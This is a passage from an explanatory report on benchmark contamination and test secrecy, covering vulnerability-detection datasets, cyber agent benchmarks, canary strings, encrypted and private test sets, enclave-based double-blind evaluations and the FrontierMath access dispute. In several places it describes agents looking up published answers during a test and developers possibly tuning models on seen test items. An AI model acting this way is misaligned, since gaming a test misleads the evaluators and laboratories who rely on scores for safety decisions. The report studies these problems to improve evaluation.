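Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid these problems. It merges four earlier collections, removes copies, puts the newest 10% of changes in the test set, and keeps all functions from the same change in one set. They trained StarCoder2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul, and it had an F1 score of 68% on BigVul's test and 3% on PrimeVul's. When they trained it on PrimeVul instead, its score on PrimeVul's test was 18%. The model is now long out of date, but the comparison is still useful evidence about the tests.

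Exact copies explain at most about 12 points of the 65-point fall, even if StarCoder2 caught every copied function in BigVul and would have missed all of them without the copies. Near copies and shared fixes may explain more. The two tests also differ in their labels, projects and share of vulnerable functions, so the fall does not measure memorisation alone.

*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) still uses PrimeVul to compare systems that look up known vulnerabilities before judging a piece of code. It builds the reference material from the training part and tests on the rest. Dividing the data by date keeps later fixes out of the reference material. However, a language model whose developer gathered code from the web after 2024 may still have been trained on PrimeVul's test functions and their labels, because they were already public.

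### Labels that the code cannot explain

Some of these tests would be unsound even if every item were new and secret. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning and found that 88% posed the problem as a yes-or-no question about a single function. They also examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three collections. Only 151 were the source of a vulnerability. The rest were mostly functions that developers had changed for other reasons, for example to match a fix elsewhere.

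For all 151 functions, the two reviewers needed information from outside the function to know that it was vulnerable. For example, one function in Google's TensorFlow library divides by a number it receives from other code, and the program crashes if that number is zero. The rest of the program might check for zero first, but nobody can tell this from the function alone. Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labelled safe, and for 82 of them they could describe a plausible program in which the function would be vulnerable.

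The table compares their estimates of label accuracy with those in Ding and colleagues' paper. Both sets of estimates apply only to functions labelled vulnerable and come from small samples.

| Collection | Exact copies among vulnerable test functions | Correct labels, Ding and colleagues | Correct labels, Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 12.7% | 25% | 39% |
| Devign | 0.6% | 24% | 47% |
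| DiverseVul | 3.3% | 60% | 65% |
| CVEfixes | 18.9% | 51.7% | not examined |

Wrong labels limit how high an accurate detector can score. If 39% of BigVul's vulnerable labels are correct and its safe labels are all correct, a perfect detector would raise no false alarms but would appear to miss 61% of the functions labelled vulnerable. Its F1 score would be 0.56, or about 0.66 after allowing for sampling error in the 39%. The best published system scored 0.96, so it must have learned to predict BigVul's labels from something other than the presence of a vulnerability.

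Risse and colleagues tested one possible explanation by training a simple classifier only on the number of times each word appears in a function, which took 30 minutes on a laptop. It scored 0.86 on BigVul and 0.62 on Devign, where the best published score was 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best system. Word counts are therefore enough for a high score on BigVul and Devign but not on DiverseVul. The experiment does not prove that the published systems relied on word counts.

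This problem differs from memorisation, and the usual remedies do not help. A detector that has learned which words go with BigVul's labels would do just as well on a secret set of new functions labelled the same way. Böhme treats this problem separately from overfitting for this reason and calls the problem statement itself invalid. Better options include giving the detector the whole program or requiring it to produce an input that demonstrates the vulnerability.

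PrimeVul's pairs remove some of the easy clues. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text, and a model has to label both correctly. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of pairs. StarCoder2 succeeded on only 2.3%, even after training on PrimeVul, mainly because it labelled both versions safe in 88% of pairs. This is stronger evidence that the model is biased towards answering "safe" than that it cannot distinguish the two versions.

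### Testing on separate vulnerability data

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well training on each collection prepares a model for other data. They made a test called BenchVul, with equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions covering 25 common types of weakness, and removed any overlap with the training collections. They also built a new training collection, TitanVul, by merging seven existing ones and using language models to reject doubtful examples. The table gives the accuracy of UniXcoder, a small model for code, after training on each collection. Guessing would score 50%.

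| Trained on | Test from the same collection | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| CleanVul | 66.5% | 69.5% | 67.4% |
| PrimeVul | 54.9% | about 64% | 70.6% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% |

The model trained on BigVul lost 26 percentage points, which Li and colleagues report as a 33% drop because they divide by the original score. It labelled about 89% of BenchVul's functions as vulnerable, so it caught most of the vulnerable ones but wrongly flagged nearly as many repaired ones.

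Four of the seven models in the table did better on BenchVul than on their own collection's test, which memorisation cannot explain. BenchVul's examples were chosen so that a reader can understand each one from a single function, and they may therefore be clearer. That choice also makes the BigVul result harder to dismiss, since the model failed on functions that should have been easier to judge.

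A test made of such functions is compatible with the finding that none of 151 vulnerable functions could be judged alone, because the two studies used different material and Li and colleagues set a weaker condition. Risse and colleagues drew random samples of mostly C code. Li and colleagues selected their examples and included weaknesses that are often visible in one place, such as passwords written into a program. They also had language models write examples for types of weakness with too few real ones. They required only that the repair make sense within one function, not proof that the original could do harm in a real program.

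TitanVul's lead also calls for some caution, because the same team built BenchVul, the test, and used language models to filter both. Adding artificial examples to TitanVul raised accuracy on BenchVul to 87.4%, but the same procedure had generated some of BenchVul's examples. None of the examples were duplicates, but the experience with LAVA and Rode0day suggests that new items from a familiar generator can still share its patterns.

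A test set drawn from a different collection can still overlap with the training data. Li and colleagues found that 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities also appear in DiverseVul, so testing a model trained on DiverseVul against PrimeVul would mostly test it on code it had seen in training.

### Agents and tasks with public solutions

A language-model agent can run programs, read files and try again after a mistake, so evaluators can give it a whole hacking task and check the outcome instead of asking whether a function is vulnerable without showing its context. The answers to these tasks can still be public. Cybench takes its tasks from past capture-the-flag contests, whose players often publish write-ups. CVE-Bench uses vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue, and anyone can read the entries and usually the fixes.

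CyberGym, another benchmark for agents, draws on ARVO, whose contents Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, describe in detail. ARVO is a collection of 6,138 vulnerabilities in 311 open-source projects, all first found by Google's OSS-Fuzz service. For each one, it provides:

- the program as it was before the fix, in a form that anyone can rebuild and run
- an input that makes the program crash
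- the change that fixed the problem
- the program after the fix

ARVO is useful for research because a tester can check automatically whether a proposed repair stops the crash, which is impossible with text-only collections such as BigVul. But each ARVO item also includes the answer, whether the task is to trigger the bug or to repair it.

Fixes are easier to memorise than crashing inputs. The median fix in ARVO adds six lines and removes two, and models can reproduce short answers more easily than long ones. A crashing input may be a long file of arbitrary bytes, which is less likely to have appeared as readable text in a model's training data. But a model that has memorised the discussion of a bug may still be able to identify which part of the program to examine, even without the exact bytes.

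ARVO gains recent items as OSS-Fuzz finds more bugs, but these become public too. ARVO can also move old bugs into other versions of a program, which produced 145 verified bugs in the five most successful projects. Moving bugs does little against memorisation, because ARVO keeps a moved bug only if the original, published input still triggers it.

ARVO also contains repeated bugs. In 1,550 cases, a crash has the same fix as another crash in the collection. ARVO keeps and marks these because several inputs are useful for checking a repair. An evaluator who splits the collection at random, without using the marks, could tune an agent on one crash and then test it on another with the same fix.

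### Comparing tasks from before and after a model's training

Evaluators can look for memorisation by comparing an agent's success on vulnerabilities published before and after its model's training data ends. A large drop on the later ones suggests that public answers had helped. However, the two groups may also differ in difficulty, and membership tests that use texts from different periods have the same weakness. Years of fuzzing remove a project's easy bugs, so its later bugs may be harder, but a project that has just joined OSS-Fuzz may still have many easy ones.

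As with reworded items, an older model can act as a control if its training ended before either group of tasks appeared. Suppose the newer model solves 60% of the earlier tasks and 45% of the later ones, while the control solves 40% and 33%. The newer model's score drops by 15 points and the control's by 7, so a general change in difficulty may not explain the remaining 8 points. This correction is rough because harder tasks need not lower the scores of a strong model and a weak one by the same amount.

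Small groups make the result less certain. With 100 tasks in each group and success rates near 50%, one model's difference between the groups has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, so finding no significant drop does not rule out a fairly large effect.

The dates can also be wrong. Mei and colleagues describe a case in which OSS-Fuzz marked a memory error as fixed and pointed to a change that only edited a README file. The real fix came nearly two years later. An evaluator who relied on the first date would misjudge when the solution became public. The relevant date is when any useful part of the answer first appeared, which may be the day of the code change rather than the day of the official report.

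### Answers found during the test

Security tasks are especially exposed to search-time leakage because they often have a unique name. Searching for a CVE number or a contest challenge's title brings up pages about it. For a published vulnerability, the affected project's current code also contains the fix.

Evaluators can read the agent's record of visited pages to count how often it found an answer, then block those pages and rerun the tasks. As with memorised items, the change in the total score is the share of affected tasks multiplied by the change in success on them. If an agent finds answers to 5% of the tasks and blocking the pages cuts its success on those tasks by 50 points, from 95% to 45%, its total score falls by only 2.5 points. If it finds answers to 40% of the tasks, the same cut lowers its total score by 20 points.

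How an evaluator blocks the web affects the result. Blocking one site may leave copies of the solutions on others. Blocking the whole web also removes manuals and programming references that a human expert would use, so the score may fall partly for reasons unrelated to leaked answers. Blocking only the pages that contain solutions gives a cleaner comparison, but someone first has to find them all.

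The test environment can reveal answers even when the agent has no web access. A copy of a project may include its later version history, which contains the fix, and a local copy of the repaired program lets the agent compare the two versions. If the task is to find the vulnerability, the evaluator has to remove both before the test, but they can stay if the task is to study a published repair.

### New bugs and unknown bugs

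DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Böhme puts the prize money at $8.5 million. The organisers planted new bugs in real open-source programs, so no write-up or repair existed for them when the systems ran. Several teams used ARVO as a benchmark while preparing. LAVA's makers had proposed a similar arrangement in 2016, with public bugs for development and unseen ones for the final comparison.

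As in AutoCTF, knowing a program can help even when its bugs are new, so the result is less informative about private software that the systems have never seen. Planted bugs may also differ from accidental ones, as LAVA's did.

Live contests offer similar protection because agents attempt new challenges at the same time as people, before players have published solutions. Evaluators can also compare the agents with people working to the same deadline. The challenges stop being secret once someone publishes a write-up, and a challenge that closely copies an older one may be familiar from the start. Some evaluators instead use unpublished *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to complete a series of steps. Nobody can look up the solutions, but outsiders also cannot easily check whether the tasks are realistic or the grading is fair.

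An agent that finds a previously unknown bug in current software gives stronger evidence, because there was no answer to memorise. But someone has to confirm that the bug was unknown. Mei and colleagues found more than 300 crashes that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed but that still affected the latest version of the software. Before they reported these to the maintainers, an agent that reported one could have appeared to discover it, even though the crash was already in the public record.

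As with fuzzers, a count of discoveries does not show what share of the bugs an agent missed. The count also depends on how much computing time the agent had and how thoroughly others had already searched. A discovery is good evidence that an agent can find that kind of vulnerability, but a failure to find any is much weaker evidence that it can't.

### How wrong scores mislead decisions about dangerous capabilities

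Laboratories and governments use hacking tests to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack. Suppose a laboratory will add stronger safeguards if its model solves at least half of the tasks in a test. The model can solve 40% of tasks it has not seen, but it has memorised a quarter of the test and solves 95% of that quarter. It scores 54%, so the laboratory restricts it even though it would fall below the threshold on unseen tasks. That could keep a useful tool from people who defend computer systems and make later warnings less credible.

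Another model can solve 60% of the working tasks, but a fifth of all the tasks are broken. It therefore scores 48%, which is below the threshold, and is released without the extra safeguards. This error is more dangerous if the threshold is set correctly. Faulty tasks are a realistic concern, since Mei and colleagues found incorrect data in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (14.5%). In a separate sample of 100 vulnerabilities, OSS-Fuzz's own tool could reproduce 37, while ARVO reproduced 81.

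Leaving out vulnerabilities that can't be reproduced can bias a security test toward simpler programs. OSS-Fuzz's tool reproduced 27 of the 47 vulnerabilities in programs with a single component but none of the 24 in programs with five or more. Success on a benchmark limited to the vulnerabilities it reproduced might therefore overstate an agent's ability to handle complicated software.

Automatic grading can also accept a change that does not fix the vulnerability. ARVO identifies a fix by finding the change that stops the crash, but sometimes that change only makes the faulty code unreachable during the test. From manually checked samples, Mei and colleagues estimate that 89.4% of the fixes ARVO identifies are correct. The estimate covers only vulnerabilities that a second dataset also includes, and those come from programs with far fewer dependencies than ARVO's average. An agent that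 has memorised nothing could pass in the same way, by only stopping the test input from causing a crash.

Evaluators also have to decide which danger they are measuring. Remembered solutions inflate the score if a test is meant to show whether a model can discover new vulnerabilities. But if the concern is whether the model could help attack unpatched computers, its knowledge of old vulnerabilities is part of the danger. Removing every task the model remembers, or cutting off its web access, would then understate the risk, because a real attacker could use both the model's memory and the web. Evaluators can test discovery with new tasks and no web access, test attacks on unpatched computers with published tasks and web access, and report the two scores separately.

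## Keeping test items secret

Secrecy can protect other benchmarks as well as cyber ranges. Benchmark makers vary widely in how strictly they guard test items. Some only label a public file so that developers can leave it out of training, while others have an independent body hold the items and run the test.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers place in their files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks with the same code in each task. A developer can search the training data for the code and remove every document that contains it. If the developer doesn't, the model may learn to recite the code, and outsiders can then detect that it was trained on documents containing the code.

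A canary string works only if developers filter for it and people who copy the test items copy the string too. If someone pastes a question into a forum without the string, the filter misses it. A developer who wants a higher score can also choose not to filter.

jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base have reproduced BIG-bench's canary string, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* also lists Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model without web access could hardly produce the string by chance, so at least one document containing it must have been in the training data.

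That document may not have contained any test items. People quote the string in blog posts about evaluation, and makers of other benchmarks have built it into their own strings so that existing filters would catch their files too. GPT-4-base's perfect recall of large portions of the code for several of 19 tested tasks is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how much the model's scores rose. A model that fails to recite the string may still have trained on the items, because it could have forgotten the string or a developer could have deleted the string and kept the questions.

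*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the canary string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company does not filter by canary string. In the discussion of *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google instead removes text containing benchmark questions, with or without the string. The commenter considered this stronger but would have preferred to do both. Google's filter can find a question reposted without the string, but it can miss a benchmark that nobody at Google thought to list, which a canary filter can find.

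### Encrypted files and licences

In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) propose that benchmark makers put test items in a password-protected archive and publish the password next to it. A person can open the archive in seconds, but a web scraper will normally collect only encrypted data, so the method works even if developers don't filter their training data. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some scrapers unpack compressed files automatically.

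They also recommend a licence that forbids distributing altered versions, such as CC BY-ND 4.0, so that nobody may repost the decrypted items. Websites that host datasets should not display test items in their online viewers. The same precautions should apply to the solved examples that researchers often include in a model's instructions, since papers tend to reprint them in plain text.

The scheme can fail if even one person who opens the archive carelessly uploads its contents. Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers want clean test data and will not cheat. They base their argument on how web crawlers work and report no experiment comparing encrypted benchmarks with plain ones. The scheme also offers little protection against search-time leakage, because the password is public and an agent that can run code could download the archive and open it.

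Encryption can't keep an answer secret if the test item came from a web page that already shows it, such as a product review with a star rating. Jacovi and colleagues advise leaving such items out of benchmarks. For other items from the web, they want benchmark makers to publish the surrounding page too, so others can check whether it reveals the answer.

### Public questions with private answers

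A benchmark's host can publish the questions, keep the answers secret and score whatever people submit. Developers then cannot train on the answer key by accident. But they can still have people answer the questions, perhaps without knowing that the questions come from a benchmark, or have a strong model answer them. Repeated scores also reveal some information about the answers, as the voting attack on leaderboards shows.

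Researchers often avoid these leaderboards. Jacovi and colleagues chose five at random from the Allen Institute for AI's website and found an average of 4.2 models per leaderboard whose developers had cited the dataset but used the public development set instead of submitting results. Leaderboards also take time and money to run, especially if people have to grade the answers, and hosts often stop running them after a while.

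### A private set beside a public one

Other benchmarks publish some complete items and keep the rest secret. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public set has probably been exposed to those items or tuned to do well on them.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge and reasoning, has 2,500 public questions. Scale Labs, which helped create it, says it keeps an additional private set to "periodically measure overfitting to the public dataset". No comparison of current models' scores on the two sets is widely known. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on the exam in 2026, a record at the time according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Without its score on the private questions, readers cannot tell whether the public answers helped the model.

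ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles and games that people can solve without specialist knowledge, has more detailed rules. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs it, divides the tasks into three groups:

- Anyone can download the public tasks.
- The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models and accepts that some may leak over time.
- Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks, which the foundation uses in its prize contest.

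As is usual on Kaggle, the 2026 contest's public standings show scores on the semi-private tasks, but scores on the private tasks decide the winners, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's system, it accepts the new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1, about as hard in ARC-AGI-2 and harder in ARC-AGI-3.

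These limits are not measured gaps, and 3 points is very strict. If each set had 120 randomly chosen tasks, the two scores of a system that solves half of them could differ by up to about 13 points by chance alone. Exceeding the limit is therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap over time, since it may narrow if the semi-private tasks leak. It can also narrow without a leak, when models approach 100% on both sets. Comparing headline results from different sets doesn't measure the gap, because the results may come from different systems. In 2025, ARC Prize reported 24% for the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks and 37.6% for the best verified commercial model, which cost 11 times as much per task.

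### An independent body that runs the test

ARC Prize runs the semi-private test on commercial models itself, so it does not have to rely on the scores companies report. NIST had a similar role in the 1992 speech tests, although laboratories ran their own recognisers.

ARC Prize's donors include AI companies. The foundation's rules bar donors from seeing hidden tasks or influencing testing or publication, and staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about its results. A panel of three academics reviews the testing policy but does not check every result, so outsiders have to trust the foundation to apply its rules.

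ARC Prize also limits which models it tests. It spends no more than $10,000 on a run and uses only one run per score. To be tested, companies that offer models over the internet must earn more than $10 million a month. This rule is meant to ensure that they have commercial reasons to build generally useful models, not just ones that do well on the benchmark. Smaller developers can report results on public tasks, but ARC Prize verifies only a few of them.

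### The company still receives the questions

A commercial model usually runs on computers that the company controls, so the company receives every question in readable form even when an independent body runs the test. The company does not receive the answer key, but it could store the questions and have someone answer them later. Jacovi and colleagues therefore treat items as compromised from the first time an evaluator sends them to a company that may train on them.

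Evaluators usually rely on contracts to keep test items secret. ARC Prize, for example, requires companies to agree not to retain its tasks. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google has long used both contracts and systems that keep no logs. But an evaluator normally can't check the company's systems, and a log kept by mistake can expose the questions even if the company meant to honour the agreement.

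Jacovi and colleagues advise evaluators to refuse to test a model until its owner offers a way to exclude test data from training. ARC Prize similarly refused to test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their questions and the model's answers for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, this requirement overrode existing agreements to retain nothing. The refusal protected ARC Prize's puzzles but left the public without a verified score for a leading model.

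Evaluators can avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers. This is easy when the developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, but companies guard the weights of their most valuable models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no company that has given an outside evaluator readable weights for a leading model to protect a benchmark.

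They instead use an *enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory. Even the owner of the computer cannot read what is inside. The test works as follows:

1. The company or the evaluator starts an enclave on a cloud server, using software that both can inspect.
2. The chip produces a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. Its manufacturer vouches for the key.
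3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it approved. Either can rebuild most of the software from public source code to confirm this.
4. The company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the overall results to the evaluator and shuts down.

Both sides may also need to hide parts of their own code. In that case, the software restricts the hidden parts to an approved list of functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.

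Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, had tried an earlier version in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours. But the model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a published biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

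In 2026 Google DeepMind put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, through two such tests. One used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and the other used private questions that Singapore's AI Safety Institute had written about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses.

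The protection still depends on the chip's keys staying secret, the software having no serious flaws, and the cloud provider not colluding with the chip manufacturer. In these pilots, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators relied heavily on the chip manufacturers to protect them from the company they were testing. The pilots used a lightweight model on a single Nvidia H100 processor, whereas the largest models need many processors. An evaluator who cannot see the weights also needs another way to confirm that they belong to the model the company offers its customers.

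### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to send problems by email or use online editors. Many of these mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions.

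Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not publicly disclose OpenAI's support until 20 December, the day OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on the benchmark. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one of Epoch's contractors objected that contributors had been unable to consider OpenAI's support when deciding whether to take part. The contractor also pointed out that many people had thought the problems were fully private.

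In reply, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch called the lack of openness a mistake and said the contract had prevented disclosure. He also said there was a "verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Critics answered that a promise not to train on the problems would not stop OpenAI from testing many experimental models on them and keeping the changes that raised the score. That would be adaptive overfitting, which competitors without access to the problems could not do. If McAleese's statement is accurate, OpenAI did not do this for o1 or o3, but the statement does not cover later models.

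Epoch's statements differed on whether a test set hidden from OpenAI already existed. Besiroglu described a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the set was still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him saying Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the new set.

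Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later clarified the contract. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, but it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. Epoch could publish results for any model but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

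By early 2026 FrontierMath had 290 problems in its main set, Tiers 1–3, and 48 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says OpenAI had all 290 main-set questions but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4 it had the questions and solutions for 28 problems and neither for the other 20. The table compares scores on those two groups, using that post and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

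| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI lacks the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result and found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But these comparisons do not rule out a fairly large effect. The 10-point difference in Tiers 1–3 has a margin of about ±15 points, so it is compatible with no advantage or with an advantage of more than 20 points.

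The Tier 4 results also suggest that the withheld problems may be easier for these models, since access to solutions should not make a model do worse. For GPT-5.2 Pro, a difference as large as the one in the table would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If the withheld problems are easier, that could hide a gain from exposure to the other problems. Results from another company's model would help separate the two effects, because that company would have had no access to either group.

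Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because of technical problems with the usual connection. The 20 withheld questions therefore reached OpenAI's computers, although Epoch's solutions did not. OpenAI could have kept the questions for later use unless its policies prevented it.

Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions to its newer collection of unsolved mathematics problems, and promises not to give any company exclusive access, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Non-exclusive access is fairer to competing companies, but the fee may exclude some researchers.

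### Errors that outsiders cannot see

Hidden problems are also hard for outsiders to correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67%.

The following month Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original total. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 remaining problems, 12 of them public. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The old version was therefore a better guide to how models ranked than to how many problems they could solve.

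Publishing the items lets outsiders look for such errors without asking permission, but it doesn't prevent them, as the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro show. Canada's industry department, ISED, says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should provide enough information for people to understand and trust their results. An evaluator can publish its methods, sample items and scoring code while keeping the test set secret, but none of these would reveal a wrong answer to a hidden problem.

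A benchmark's maker could let a few independent experts check a random selection of hidden items under a confidentiality agreement. If 42% of the problems need correction or removal, a random selection of five has about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. However, each additional reviewer could leak the items, and checking is slow. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take several days.

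## Replacing test items with new ones

Benchmark makers can publish test items and keep replacing them instead of keeping them secret. Some collect problems that appeared after a model's training, and others generate variants of old problems from templates. Benchmark makers can also ask about events that have not happened yet. New items prevent a model from recalling the answer, but they make it harder to compare scores from different months because the scores come from different tests.

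### Collecting problems by date

A language model's *training cutoff* is the date of the latest text in its training data. A problem that first appears after that date cannot have been in the data. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, used this idea to build a programming benchmark that grows over time:

1. Collect problems from regular contests on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, and record the date of each contest.
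2. Find the model's training cutoff. If the developer has not published one, use the model's release date.
3. Score the model only on problems from after that date.
4. To compare several models, use only problems that are newer than all their cutoffs.

By May 2024 the benchmark had 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023. A 33-billion-parameter base model from DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month Jain and colleagues give for the model's release. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so chance could move a monthly score by about 20 points, but hardly by 60. GPT-4o's scores also dropped on problems published after its stated cutoff. Codestral, a programming model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. That difference is about as large as the margin of error, so it is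 weak evidence by itself.

The later LeetCode problems were probably not much harder, because the scores of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models stayed fairly level over the same months. DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly stable. The most likely explanation is that the training data for both models included LeetCode problems in particular. All these models are now long out of date.

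Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on new mathematics contests within hours or days of each one. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school contest with 30 problems a year. To correct for difficulty, they used human results, expecting a model that matched the top 10% of people in 2025 to do the same in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 problems than this predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest. Contamination would produce this pattern if developers' data contained more copies of the better-known problems.

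LiveBench, described by Cheng and colleagues, regularly updates a mixture of mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. SWE-rebench does the same for software repair tasks like those in SWE-bench. To build it, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 code changes that developers had linked to problem reports, which automatic filters reduced to 153,400. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the project's tests before and after the human fix. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and all those failures disappeared afterwards. This produced 21,336 tasks, 294 of which form the benchmark.

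The table shows the share of tasks that some of the models solved. The last two columns are for new tasks from 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | January tasks | March–April tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | not given | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
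| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |

Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the scores on SWE-bench Verified. But engineers screened the tasks in that benchmark, while the automatic pipeline that collects the new tasks lets through some that are vague or impossible. The model that judged whether a task's tests were fair agreed with human reviewers only 67% of the time, and always giving the more common answer would have matched them 56% of the time. Faulty tasks could therefore explain much of the gap between scores on the old and new tasks. GPT-4.1's drop between January and March–April is also uninformative, because each period had only about 110 tasks.

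### Why a later date may not be enough

A stated cutoff often covers only pretraining, and developers may use newer material in post-training. They can also update a model after release without changing its name. Balunovic and colleagues acknowledge that a company could in theory add a contest's problems to its training data before they test its model, but they consider a few days too short for this in practice.

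A new problem may also resemble one that is already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems, over a quarter of the contest, and of one HMMT problem. Most were among the easier problems, so the overlap probably had little effect on the overall results.

Items also age, but researchers continue to call them new. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, used a release of LiveCodeBench whose newest problems date from April 2025. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes problems from August 2024 to May 2025 as recent and a rigorous test on unfamiliar material. Both papers appeared in September 2026, when the newest of these problems had been public for over a year. The problems may still be new to an older model, but the benchmark's name doesn't guarantee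 that.

Models with web access can also look up the answers to new items, which are often public. MathArena now includes ArXivMath, a monthly set of questions about results in new mathematics papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by members of the MathArena team, explains that models must answer these questions without searching the web because the source papers are online. The team also rejects questions whose answers a model could infer from earlier work cited in the source paper.

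Date-based tests have nevertheless shown an improvement on new problems that is too large for memorised solutions to explain. In 2025, the best model then available scored just under 5% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the new edition, which was held in the month of the model's release.

### Generating variants from a template

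New versions of an old problem are cheaper to make than entirely new problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started with problems from GSM8K and replaced their names and numbers with variables. One of the problems is about the price of a phone call:

> A call costs *p* dollars a minute for the first *a* minutes and *q* dollars a minute after that. How much does a call of *T* minutes cost?

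The answer is

a × p + (T − a) × q

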